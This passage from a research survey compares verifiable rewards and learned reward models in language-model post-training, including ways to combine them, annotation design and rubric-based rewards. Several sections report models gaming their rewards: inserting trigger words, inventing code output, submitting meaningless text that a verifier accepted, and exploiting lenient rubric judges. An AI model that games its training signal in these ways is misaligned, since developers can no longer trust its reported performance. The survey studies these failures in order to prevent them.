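Egashira and colleagues built verifiers with flaws that a model could learn to exploit. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of long decimal numbers. A program can always compute the right answer to these sums, so the researchers could measure true accuracy as well as the flawed reward. With a correct verifier, both models went from about 20% accuracy to about 90%.

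Some of the flawed verifiers accepted any reply that contained a chosen word. When the word was typical of a polite opening, the model added the opening and mostly still calculated properly. Accuracy stalled at about 64%, because once every reply contained the word, every reply earned the same reward. Another word was associated with writing computer code. The model began to write code it couldn't run and to invent the output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared to 85.6% with a correct verifier.

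To explain the difference, the researchers scored each trigger by the average true advantage of the replies that contained it. In a group with two right and two wrong replies, the right ones have a true advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, so a trigger that appears only in the wrong replies scores −1. Triggers that were common at the start led to collapse if their scores were negative and to a plateau if their scores were positive. Rare triggers with negative scores died out.

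Another verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, and accuracy plateaued. Halving the range so that the verifier accepted errors in only one direction lowered the initial error rate but made the results worse, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

False negatives were easier to recover from. When a verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy at arithmetic then improved. The switch would still be a problem for a developer who wanted answers in English.

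Huang and colleagues saw a model exploit a verifier in which no one had deliberately planted a flaw. To recover correct answers that rule-based checks reject, they had a small language model recheck every rejection. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on six maths benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%. They then trained the rechecking model on examples of good verification, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on a fixed test.

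Training with the improved verifier went worse. After about 450 steps, the reward rose while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell, because the model had learned to submit meaningless text that the verifier accepted. The best checkpoint scored only 55.6%. In a similar run on general science, the model's test score fell from 36.4% to 35.9%, whereas training with the rules alone had raised it to 41.4%.

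A verifier trained to output a verdict without first writing out its reasoning was much more robust. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to influence the verdict.

### Whether a cheap verifier is good enough

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. Their verifiers were judge models that graded replies against rubrics, so they didn't test answer keys or unit tests. Three expensive frontier models graded the results.

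Training with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, as the verifier gave scores averaging 1 point below those from the best verifier tested in each setting. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model. An even cheaper verifier averaged 2.7 points below the best, but on one medical test it was 6.2 points below and achieved only 46% of the available improvement. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing the training results, so a developer choosing in advance might do worse.

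Agreement with the frontier graders did not reliably predict which verifier would train the best model. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with those graders about equally well, at 0.76 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with Gemma scored 0.34, while the one trained with Qwen3 8B scored below its untrained baseline. In the second case the model was in effect grading its own answers and may have missed the same errors it made when writing them, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

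Other studies find more harm from weak judges. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than it was before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, a weak judge graded medical answers against rubrics, and the share of newly credited criteria that it credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

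Much of the disagreement disappears once the studies are sorted by kind of error:

| Kind of error | Typical result in training |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, and a lower final score if training is short or includes a penalty for straying from the starting model |
| Rejections tied to format or language | A delay, and sometimes an odd habit that avoids the rejection |
| Wrong keys that match the model's own mistakes | A loss that grows with the share of wrong keys |
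| Weak tests that the model does not learn to exploit | An inflated reward with little effect on real accuracy |
| False positives that the model can learn to trigger | A plateau or collapse |

The kind of error doesn't fully explain how much harm it does. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under random errors, and in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the synthesis used a Qwen model.

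Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test specifically for exploitable errors or run controlled repeats with different random seeds. Their runs lasted about 100 steps, whereas the failures that Huang and colleagues observed began after roughly 200 to 450. Steps aren't directly comparable between the two set-ups, but a short run gives a model less time to find a flaw. The study supports using a cheap judge for short runs of this kind, provided someone checks the results independently, but it doesn't show that the judge would stay reliable under longer training.

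### Human checking after a task moves to a verifier

The reward curve can't provide that check. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers generally can't detect wrongly accepted answers from what they observe during such training. Someone has to audit a sample of verdicts, and the right sample depends on whether the verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones.

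Rejections by answer-matching rules need rechecking. Cai and colleagues send a random share of them to a second verifier. If the rules accept 600 answers and reject 400, and a recheck of 40 rejections finds 8 correct answers, then about 80 of the 400 rejected answers are correct. The false-negative rate is therefore 80/680, or about 12%.

They then give each rejected answer a weight of −0.88 and each accepted one +0.12. Of the correct answers, 88% get +0.12 and 12% get −0.88, so their weights average zero and, on average, only the wrong answers change the model. However, Gupta and Joshi report that this correction failed when wrong keys matched the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. In that case, only rechecking the keys worked.

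With unit tests, passes need more scrutiny than failures. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes learning only from a verifier's rejections and treating a pass as unproven. This suits a test suite with too few cases, but would work poorly with a maths checker that rejects half of all correct answers. Another option is to repair the tests. In one study of MBPP, fixing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of the reward that wrong programs received.

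Occasional access to a fully reliable verifier also helps. Egashira and colleagues found that using one every tenth step mostly fixed the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using one every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work.

In mixed training, if a checker rejects a whole group of correct answers because of their format, only the reward model is left to rank them. One audit in the synthesis found that wrong rejections tend to cluster in this way, although shared difficulty may explain part of the pattern.

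When unit tests replace annotators for the login function, a charming explanation can no longer make up for broken code. But if the tests don't include a wrong password with an accented letter, they will reward fixes that fail to handle it until someone reads the accepted code and adds that case.

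## Controlled comparisons of ways to combine the two rewards

A developer who has both a verifier and a reward model needs a rule for combining them. Four procedures are common:

- Routing sends each prompt to one kind of reward. Maths problems go to the verifier, and requests for advice go to the reward model.
- Gating lets the verifier decide whether a reply ranks high or low. The reward model only orders the replies within the passes and within the fails.
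- Weighting multiplies each reward by a fixed number and adds the results.
- Staging trains the model with one reward, then continues from the finished model with the other.

### The login function under each procedure

Suppose again that the model writes four fixes for the login function. Two pass the tests, and the reward model gives them 4 (a curt reply) and 5 (a friendlier one). Two fail, and it gives them 9 (a charming reply) and 6. Under gating, passes earn between 0.9 and 1.1 and fails between −0.1 and 0.1, depending on the reward model's score. GRPO then produces these advantages:

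| Procedure | Curt good fix | Friendlier good fix | Charming broken fix | Plain broken fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing to the tests | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Routing to the reward model | −1.07 | −0.53 | +1.60 | 0.00 |
| Gating | +0.78 | +1.18 | −0.78 | −1.18 |
| Weighting, with the score multiplied by 0.3 | −0.29 | +0.59 | +1.18 | −1.47 |

Routing works here only if the request goes to the tests, and even then training doesn't reward courtesy. If a developer classifies the request as conversation because its wording is chatty, training favours the charming reply with the broken fix.

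If the subjective score is multiplied by a weight and added to the test reward, a polite wrong answer beats a curt right one when its lead in subjective score, times the weight, exceeds the 1 point for passing the tests. The charming but wrong fix leads the curt, correct one by 5 points, so it wins at any weight above 0.2. A weight of 0.1 would be safe on a ten-point scale, but many reward models have no fixed scale, so a weight that is safe for one prompt may be too large for another.

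Gating removes this risk as long as the ranges for passes and fails don't overlap, but it also keeps the reward model from correcting the tests' mistakes. If the tests reject a good fix because its error message is worded differently, the fix can earn at most 0.1, however highly the reward model scores it. An unguarded fix that wrongly passes the tests earns at least 0.9. A weighted sum could sometimes correct such errors.

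When the two rewards are applied in stages, the result depends on how much of the first stage's training persists through the second. If the reward model comes second, it scores the fixes as in the second row of the table, and only the training from the first stage keeps the code working.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that giving an objective a larger weight often fails to prioritise it when another objective is much easier, because the model still concentrates on the easier one. A stricter gate, which grants the easier reward only if the harder one reaches a threshold, worked better. Their tasks combined accuracy with format, length or the absence of bugs, so the results may not apply to tone. They also normalise each reward separately before adding them, which handles unequal scales. With equal weights, however, the charming broken fix would still rank first, scoring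 +0.60 against +0.47 for the friendlier good fix.

### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

Comparisons of RLVR with RLHF usually change the prompts and the reward together, so they can't show which change caused the result. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied them separately. Yin, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model without post-training, on 5,000 prompts per run. Every run used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that compares each reply's reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. Each run made 15 passes through the prompts in 60 rounds and took about three hours on eight processors.

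The maths prompts were competition problems, and a rule-based verifier checked the final answers. The web prompts were questions, mostly from science and engineering, with reference answers, and a small model compared each final answer with the reference. The chat prompts had no reference answers. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, could score replies to all three kinds of prompt and was never given a reference answer.

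The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH-500, three years of AIME (a harder mathematics competition) and HumanEval. The last two columns give win rates in conversation.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
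| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half web, half chat | Verifier for web, reward model for chat | 77.6 | 11.4 | 81.1 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
| Half maths, half chat | Verifier for maths, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
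| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of prompts and reward made little difference to mathematics scores. Training on chat prompts with the reward model came within 0.6 points (three problems) of training on maths prompts with the verifier on MATH-500, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. The verifier's lead on AIME, 14.3 against 11.7, is larger but still uncertain, because one of the mixed runs went from 12.9 to 14.4 on AIME when Yin and colleagues repeated it with a different random seed.

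On conversation, the reward and the prompts both mattered. With a verifier, the AlpacaEval 2 score stayed between 29.9 and 35.1. Other researchers trained General-Reasoner-4B with the same kind of verifier on 46 times as many web prompts, and it scored 30.3, so more verifiable data doesn't seem to help. Switching from the verifier to the reward model added 4.4 points on maths prompts and 12.7 on web prompts, where good replies can differ in more than the final answer.

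All the conversation scores came from model judges, and the size of the lead depends on the judge. Chat training beat maths training on AlpacaEval 2 by 31 points with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as judge, but by 13 points with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The chat-trained model wrote longer replies, with a median of 729 tokens against about 440 for the verifier-trained models. AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for length, and chat training still led by 77.0 to 62.8 on Arena-Hard after a similar adjustment. No people compared the replies, so the scores may reflect some preferences that the judges share with the reward model.

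The two maths-and-chat runs differ only in whether a verifier or the reward model scores the maths half. On MATH-500, the verifier run scored 81.0, while the reward-model run scored 78.6 and its repeat 80.6, so the verifier's advantage on mathematics is within the variation between runs. The verifier run's disadvantage on AlpacaEval 2 looks more reliable, as it scored 46.5 against 54.0 and 52.5. Most of its remaining gap to pure chat training may come from having only 2,500 chat prompts. In a separate test, chat training on about 3,000 prompts scored 46.4, almost the same as the verifier run.

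Yin and colleagues also trained in stages:

| Order of training | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths with verifier, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Web with verifier, then chat with reward model | 80.0 | 14.2 | 82.3 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat with reward model, then maths with verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 80.5 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
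| Chat with reward model, then web with verifier | 79.6 | 12.2 | 85.4 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

Training on maths first gave the best MATH-500 score of any 4-billion-parameter run. However, each stage was as long as a full single-stage run, so the staged models had twice the training, and the comparison can't show that staging beats mixing. Training on maths after chat lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2. Using web prompts instead of maths in the second stage mostly avoided this loss.

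The similar maths scores could be due to memorised test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B shows the same signs of having memorised MATH-500 problems as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which improves on that test even with random rewards. Yin and colleagues did not run a control with random rewards. Still, the three runs they examined on each AIME exam all beat the untrained model on the 2026 exam with one attempt per problem. Qwen3 came out in 2025, so it can't have memorised that exam.

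A change of format can also look like a gain in skill. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) rescored the outputs of four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, before and after training on mathematics. Under common scoring programs, average scores on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics rose by 22.5 points after training. The gain was only 4.0 points with a program that also recognised answers written in plain text. Most of the difference arose because the trained models put their answers in a box, where the common programs check first.

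Yin and colleagues checked for this on MATH-500 and found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%, so most of that gain is real. The coding gains are less certain. The verifier-trained model scored 7.3% on HumanEval after one pass through the maths prompts and 81.1% after five. Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the expected format.

Other models showed the same pattern for conversation. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 63.6 on AlpacaEval 2 after chat training and 35.6 after maths training with the verifier. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 35.1 and 23.3. But the Llama model hardly improved on MATH-500 with any of the rewards, scoring 43.6 before training and between 42.6 and 47.8 after, so its similar maths scores are weak evidence that the choice of reward doesn't matter.

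### When chat training damages mathematics

An earlier experiment gave a much worse result for chat training. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with online DPO, in which the model writes new replies throughout training. For each maths problem, they paired a randomly chosen correct reply with an incorrect one. For each chat prompt, they paired the replies that the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored highest and lowest. The two rewards don't need a common scale because every prompt yields one preferred and one rejected reply.

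The combined run put both kinds of prompt in every batch. GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard replies.

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 27.8 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 50.4 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 57.1 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 30.4 | 62.3 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 61.2 |

The combined run kept nearly all the maths gain and beat chat-only training on Arena-Hard. However, it drew on 50,000 chat prompts and the chat-only run on 1,000, so its higher Arena-Hard score doesn't show that maths prompts help conversation. The paper's AlpacaEval 2 figures for this comparison are less reliable, because those for the untrained and chat-only models are identical to Arena-Hard scores that a different judge gave elsewhere in the paper.

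Chat training cut the MATH-500 score by 12.4 points in Lanchantin and colleagues' study but raised it by 7.6 in Yin and colleagues' main experiment. Starting from an instruction-tuned Llama model doesn't fully explain the difference, because Yin and colleagues' smaller Llama model rose from 43.6 to 47.2 after chat training. The studies also used different reward models, algorithms and lengths of training. Lanchantin and colleagues went through their chat prompts about 47 times, while Yin and colleagues went through theirs 15 times. Lanchantin and colleagues' model also learned to write longer replies because the reward model gave them higher scores. More passes may have given the model more opportunity to exploit such errors, but neither study tested this.

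*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) supports the more favourable result. Its open-ended reward compares replies with reference replies instead of using a preference-based reward model. Open-ended training alone brought the average on maths benchmarks to 49.8, and mixed training brought it to 51.9. Training on maths alone did little for open-ended tasks, where the model averaged 22.6, compared with 30.7 after mixed training.

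The order of stages can matter even without a reward model, so noisy human labels don't explain all the damage from staging. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models on mathematics and on following precise instructions, with a verifier for each. Maths training raised the average success rate on instructions but reduced the number of prompts that the model could solve at least once in 32 attempts. When instruction training came first, rewards varied less across the model's later attempts at maths problems, which weakened the training signal for GRPO.

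### Letting the verifier decide

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested a form of gating called HERO. They first compared checkers on 750 answers to maths problems that are hard to verify. The best rule-based checker accepted 68% of correct answers and no wrong ones. A reward model for mathematics, with a low passing threshold, accepted 92% of correct answers but also 46% of wrong ones.

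HERO combines the two by working out where a reply's reward-model score falls between the lowest and highest scores of the replies that received the same verdict. Call this position q, with 0 for the lowest and 1 for the highest:

reward for a fail = −α + 2αq

reward for a pass = 1 − β + 2βq

α and β set the width of each range. With both at 0.1, the login fixes earn rewards of 0.9, 1.1, 0.1 and −0.1, which give the advantages in the gating row above. As with a small weight, a narrow range limits the reward model's influence only when the group contains both passes and fails.

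Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 2,000 maths problems after a short round of SFT. Each cell below gives the average score on four easy-to-verify tests, then the average on two hard-to-verify tests. The SFT model scored 48.2 and 47.1.

| Training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
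| Half of each | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO came first in every row, but its lead was small when all the training problems were hard to verify. Those were problems on which a generated answer had failed the checker, so some were probably hard to solve rather than hard to verify. The reward model's scores on the four easy-to-verify tests are identical in the last two rows, which suggests a copying mistake in the paper. With a weaker starting model, OctoThinker-8B, HERO had the best average in all six comparisons, by 2.0 to 5.6 points.

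Weighted sums of the two rewards did worse than HERO. With three different weights, they scored 55.9 to 58.7 on the easy-to-verify tests, about the same as the verifier alone. On HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-verify tests, the sums appear to have scored 60.2 to 61.4, compared with 61.0 for the verifier and 73.2 for HERO. Part of HERO's lead came from an extra step that gives more weight to prompts whose replies vary widely in reward-model score. Without that step, HERO scored 60.8 on the easy-to-verify tests and 69.4 on HardVerify-Math. HardVerify-Math has only 250 problems, so the remaining lead of about eight points is about twice its standard error. The paper averages over eight seeds by sampling repeated answers from a trained model, without repeating the training.

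In HERO's experiments, ranking the answers that failed the check helped more than ranking those that passed. This fits the checker's main weakness, which is that it rejects some correct answers. But the reward model had learned mainly from maths answers that a program could check, so its scores estimate correctness. The results don't show how gating works when the second reward concerns tone or helpfulness.

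Two other results count against simply adding the two rewards. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, did better with verifiable rewards alone than when reward-model scores were added, because the scores seemed to introduce noise. In *VeriGate* (2026), adding the verifier's reward at every step of a solution worked worse than a gated design, though the second reward graded reasoning steps.

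A reward model can still help when it is used more narrowly. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a verifier to follow instructions in Russian. To penalise replies that technically obeyed an instruction but were poor in other ways, the developers compared each reply's reward-model score with a threshold for that prompt. The best threshold was the average score of eight replies from a much larger model. The threshold varies by prompt because a score of 6 may be excellent for one prompt and mediocre for another.

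### Whether to confine preference-based reward to what cannot be checked

The simplest argument for limiting the use of a reward model is that developers can inspect a verifier and work out what it rewards. A developer who reads the login tests can see that no test checks for unguarded fixes and add one, but can't find a reward model's tendency to favor confident wording by reading its weights. A program also gives the same score every time at almost no cost. Verma recommends making a task verifiable wherever possible.

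Reward models can also fail quickly under training. When Tao and colleagues trained with only the reward model on hard-to-verify problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to almost zero by step 150. On easy-to-verify problems, the same reward model brought accuracy to about 80% without a collapse. Using the reward model only where no check exists therefore protects the checkable tasks but not the others, where its errors may be easiest to exploit.

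Yin and colleagues found evidence against limiting reward models to subjective prompts. A good reward model recovered most of the verifier's gains on maths prompts and also improved conversation. They suggest that it had learned something about correctness from its preference data, which is plausible because developers can create preference pairs from correctness checks. The argument for using a reward model everywhere may therefore depend partly on verifiers having supplied some of the model's training labels.

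Training with a reward model doesn't improve everything, though, since a reply can score highly and still break an instruction. The four reasoning models that Bhaskar and colleagues trained on chat prompts after SFT all improved greatly at conversation, but three scored slightly lower on IFBench, a test of instruction following. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, rose from 14.3 to 50.4 on WildBench but fell from 24.8 to 22.1 on IFBench.

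Many requests, like the login one, also involve both kinds of quality, so sorting by prompt is too coarse. For about 13,000 open-ended prompts, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* combined rubric scores, an overall score and small programs that check explicit constraints. For most of training, the combination scored higher on IFEval than either kind of model-based score alone. IFEval measures how well models follow explicit instructions, so a reward that checks them has an advantage.

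The results favour using a reliable verifier to decide correctness and the reward model to choose among replies with the same verdict. They give less support to banning the reward model from checkable prompts, because in Yin and colleagues' paired runs the ban brought no clear gain in mathematics and lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by about seven points. Strict gating is much less attractive if the verifier often rejects correct answers.

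The disagreement depends largely on how accurate a reward model remains while another model trains against it, but none of these experiments varied the noise in the labels used to train the reward model. Yin and colleagues did try three reward models, and the resulting chat models scored 61.2, 54.0 and 53.5 on AlpacaEval 2. All three reward models had learned from the same preference data, so they probably shared its errors. The runs were also short, and the trained models had at most 8 billion parameters.

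A direct test would make four versions of one set of preference labels, three with 0%, 10% or 30% of the labels reversed and one with a length bias, and train a reward model on each. Routing, gating, weighting and staging would then each be run with all four reward models. Routing ought to keep the noise out of the maths rewards, but both tasks train the same weights, so a habit learned from noisy chat rewards could still appear in explanations of code. With two seeds each and runs as long as Yin and colleagues used, the 32 runs would take about five days on one eight-processor machine, not counting the time needed to train the reward models or have people judge the conversations.

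## Asking people narrower questions

Every procedure for combining rewards starts from a finished reward model. Developers can also intervene earlier, by changing the questions they ask annotators or choosing which replies annotators judge.

### What an overall preference mixes together

When an annotator picks the better of two login fixes, she weighs correctness, tone and safety, but the label records only her choice. Suppose annotators value a working fix at 1 point and a charming message at 1.5. A broken fix with a charming message then leads a working fix without one by 0.5 points and wins 62% of the labels. Any other two values with the same 0.5 gap would also produce 62%, so nobody can tell from the labels how much annotators value correctness.

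If the developer asks about correctness and friendliness separately, the same annotators will call the working fix more correct 73% of the time and the charming reply with the broken function friendlier 82% of the time. The developer still has to combine the two results, but can set one rule for how much friendliness may offset a mistake instead of leaving that to each annotator.

Separate questions help less if an overall impression affects every answer. Psychologists call this the halo effect, a term that *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces to Thorndike's 1920 work. If half of the 1.5 points for charm carries over into the answers about correctness, the working fix leads by only 0.25 points and wins 56% of the comparisons on correctness. If more than two-thirds carries over, the broken fix wins most of them. Hosking and colleagues, whose annotators gave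 lower factuality ratings to replies taken from other prompts, suggest precise instructions, several examples and knowledgeable annotators as a partial remedy. A developer could also ask someone who sees only the code to judge correctness.

Labels for single attributes also help show where a judge model can replace people. In *Play Favorites* (2025), judge models' ratings matched human ratings more closely on attributes where people agreed. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that four judge models rated helpfulness 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than people did on a five-point scale. A developer can subtract a consistent gap like that. The paper recommends closer human oversight for emotional and safety-critical attributes.

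### From written feedback to yes-or-no principles

With a fixed list of attributes, the developer has to guess in advance what will matter. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, take the attributes from annotators' written comments instead. The name stands for Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback. The researchers started from HelpSteer3-Feedback, a public dataset of 40,821 prompts with two replies each, in which up to three people had written a short paragraph about each reply. They then worked in four steps:

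1. A language model, DeepSeek V3, lists the principles that each comment mentions. It marks each one as met, unmet or partly met and cites the supporting words. One comment says that a code fix solves the problem but has no inline comment where "<=" became "<". This gives the principle "includes inline comments", with the answer no.
2. A program removes principles whose cited words don't appear in the comment (2.2%). The researchers also drop "helpfulness", because it is an overall verdict, and anything partly met (13.8%), because annotators may mean different amounts by "partly".
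3. They keep a principle only if every other annotator of the same reply mentioned something close to it in meaning. This reduces 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 once similar ones from different annotators count as one.
4. They train Llama-3.3-70B to answer yes or no when given a prompt, a reply and a principle.

The reward is the logarithm of the model's probability for "yes" minus the logarithm of its probability for "no". A 90% probability of "yes" gives 2.2. A 50% probability gives 0, a fixed reference point that a Bradley–Terry score lacks.

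Three volunteers checked 126 extracted principles, and their majority verdict matched the extracted answer 88.9% of the time. This tests whether a principle reflects the comment it came from, but the comment itself may be wrong. If all three annotators praise a broken login fix as correct, the reward model learns to score it as correct.

The consensus step removes isolated discoveries along with isolated mistakes. If only one annotator in three notices that the code logs passwords, the step discards her remark. Wang and colleagues tried a looser and a stricter similarity threshold, and both made the reward model less accurate.

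The table compares the results with those of a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and replies. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test whether a reward model prefers correct replies. PrincipleBench, which the researchers built from 487 human-labelled samples, also covers qualities such as clarity and repetition.

| Reward model | RM-Bench, easy pairs | RM-Bench, hard pairs | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
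|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 89.2 | 64.2 | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Yes-or-no principles | 85.5 | 80.5 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| The same model, using only "accuracy of information" | 85.3 | 79.6 | 81.9 | 70.9 | Not reported |
| A version that reasons before answering | 88.9 | 83.4 | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

Each hard pair in RM-Bench contains a correct reply in a plain style and a wrong reply in a more elaborate one, so the 16-point gain there is good evidence that narrower questions reduce the influence of style. However, part of the overall lead arises because the researchers gave their model a principle suited to each test category, while the Bradley–Terry model saw only the prompt and reply. With one principle throughout, the lead shrinks to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and 2.0 on JudgeBench. JudgeBench has only a few hundred pairs, so the 2.0-point lead could be due to chance.

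Wang and colleagues then used the reasoning version to train Qwen3-32B. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a newer edition of the conversation benchmark, rose from 44.0 to 55.6. Training with the Bradley–Terry model raised it to 47.5. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't reason before it answers, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the eight-point difference comes from the principles.

### Rubrics and who writes them

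A rubric divides up the question before anyone has seen a reply. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write criteria for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. The models worked from a reference answer, which stood in for an expert, and classed each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version of the method, a judge model checks each criterion separately:

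reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A rubric for the login request might have two essential criteria, that the function works and that it keeps passwords out of the logs. Explaining the crash is important, and not blaming the user is optional. A working fix that logs passwords but explains the crash without blaming the user earns 2.0 out of 3.0, the same as a safe, working fix that explains nothing and blames the user. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a route to reward hacking, because a model can make up for a missed critical criterion by meeting easier ones. One remedy is to group several criteria into a single item that counts only if all of them are met.

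Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10. This avoids choosing weights by hand, but it brings back an overall judgement in which style can outweigh a mistake.

The researchers compared sources of criteria by training on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which physicians had written rubrics. They tested the models on 1,000 others:

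| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One mark, without a rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| One mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

The physicians' criteria gave no advantage over criteria that a model wrote from a good answer. When the model wrote criteria without that answer, scores were about four points lower. In the main experiments, however, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the final models, so the scores may include gains from exploiting its mistakes.

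Reference answers introduce errors of their own. In one published example, a patient needs sodium bicarbonate, and the reference answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents over four hours, although its formula gives 780. The rubric lists 150 as essential. If the reference were wrong, the reward would be wrong too, as with a faulty answer key in mathematics.

A mistake in the question can also be copied into the rubric. One chemistry prompt contains the word "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers, and its rubric requires an explanation of how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. Wording can even reverse a criterion. Gunjal and colleagues add points when a pitfall criterion is satisfied, on the assumption that each one describes avoiding an error. But the pitfall criterion in the bicarbonate example reads "Does not mention the risks", so a judge that took it literally would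 reward a reply for leaving out the risks.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* builds rewards without human annotators or reference answers. Before training, GPT-5 writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and a smaller model writes programs to check constraints such as a word limit. A third model marks each criterion as met, partly met or unmet. Annotators' mistakes can't enter these rewards directly, but anything GPT-5 overlooks will be missing from the rubric for every reply to that prompt.

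Model-written rubrics can miss important criteria. *RubricBench* (2026) describes a coding request that nobody could fully satisfy. The human-written rubric required the reply to admit this, while the model-written one listed implementation details, so it penalised an honest reply for missing code and rewarded a made-up solution. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that generated rubrics for HealthBench missed the detailed clinical criteria in human-written ones. This is compatible with Gunjal and colleagues' result, because their best model-written rubrics took that detail from the reference answers.

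The judge can also misapply a sound criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined 53,447 cases in which a judge gave credit during training but three stronger models all refused it. They sorted the mistakes into three groups of similar size:

- The reply met only part of a criterion with several parts (36%).
- The judge read in something that the reply never stated (35%).
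- The reply dealt with a related idea or the general topic instead of the specific point (29%).

A criterion such as "explains the crash and shows how to prevent it" should be split in two, because a judge may give credit to a response that meets only part of it. Even with split criteria, a better judge makes a large difference. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model. On HealthBench, the model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

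### Choosing which pairs people label

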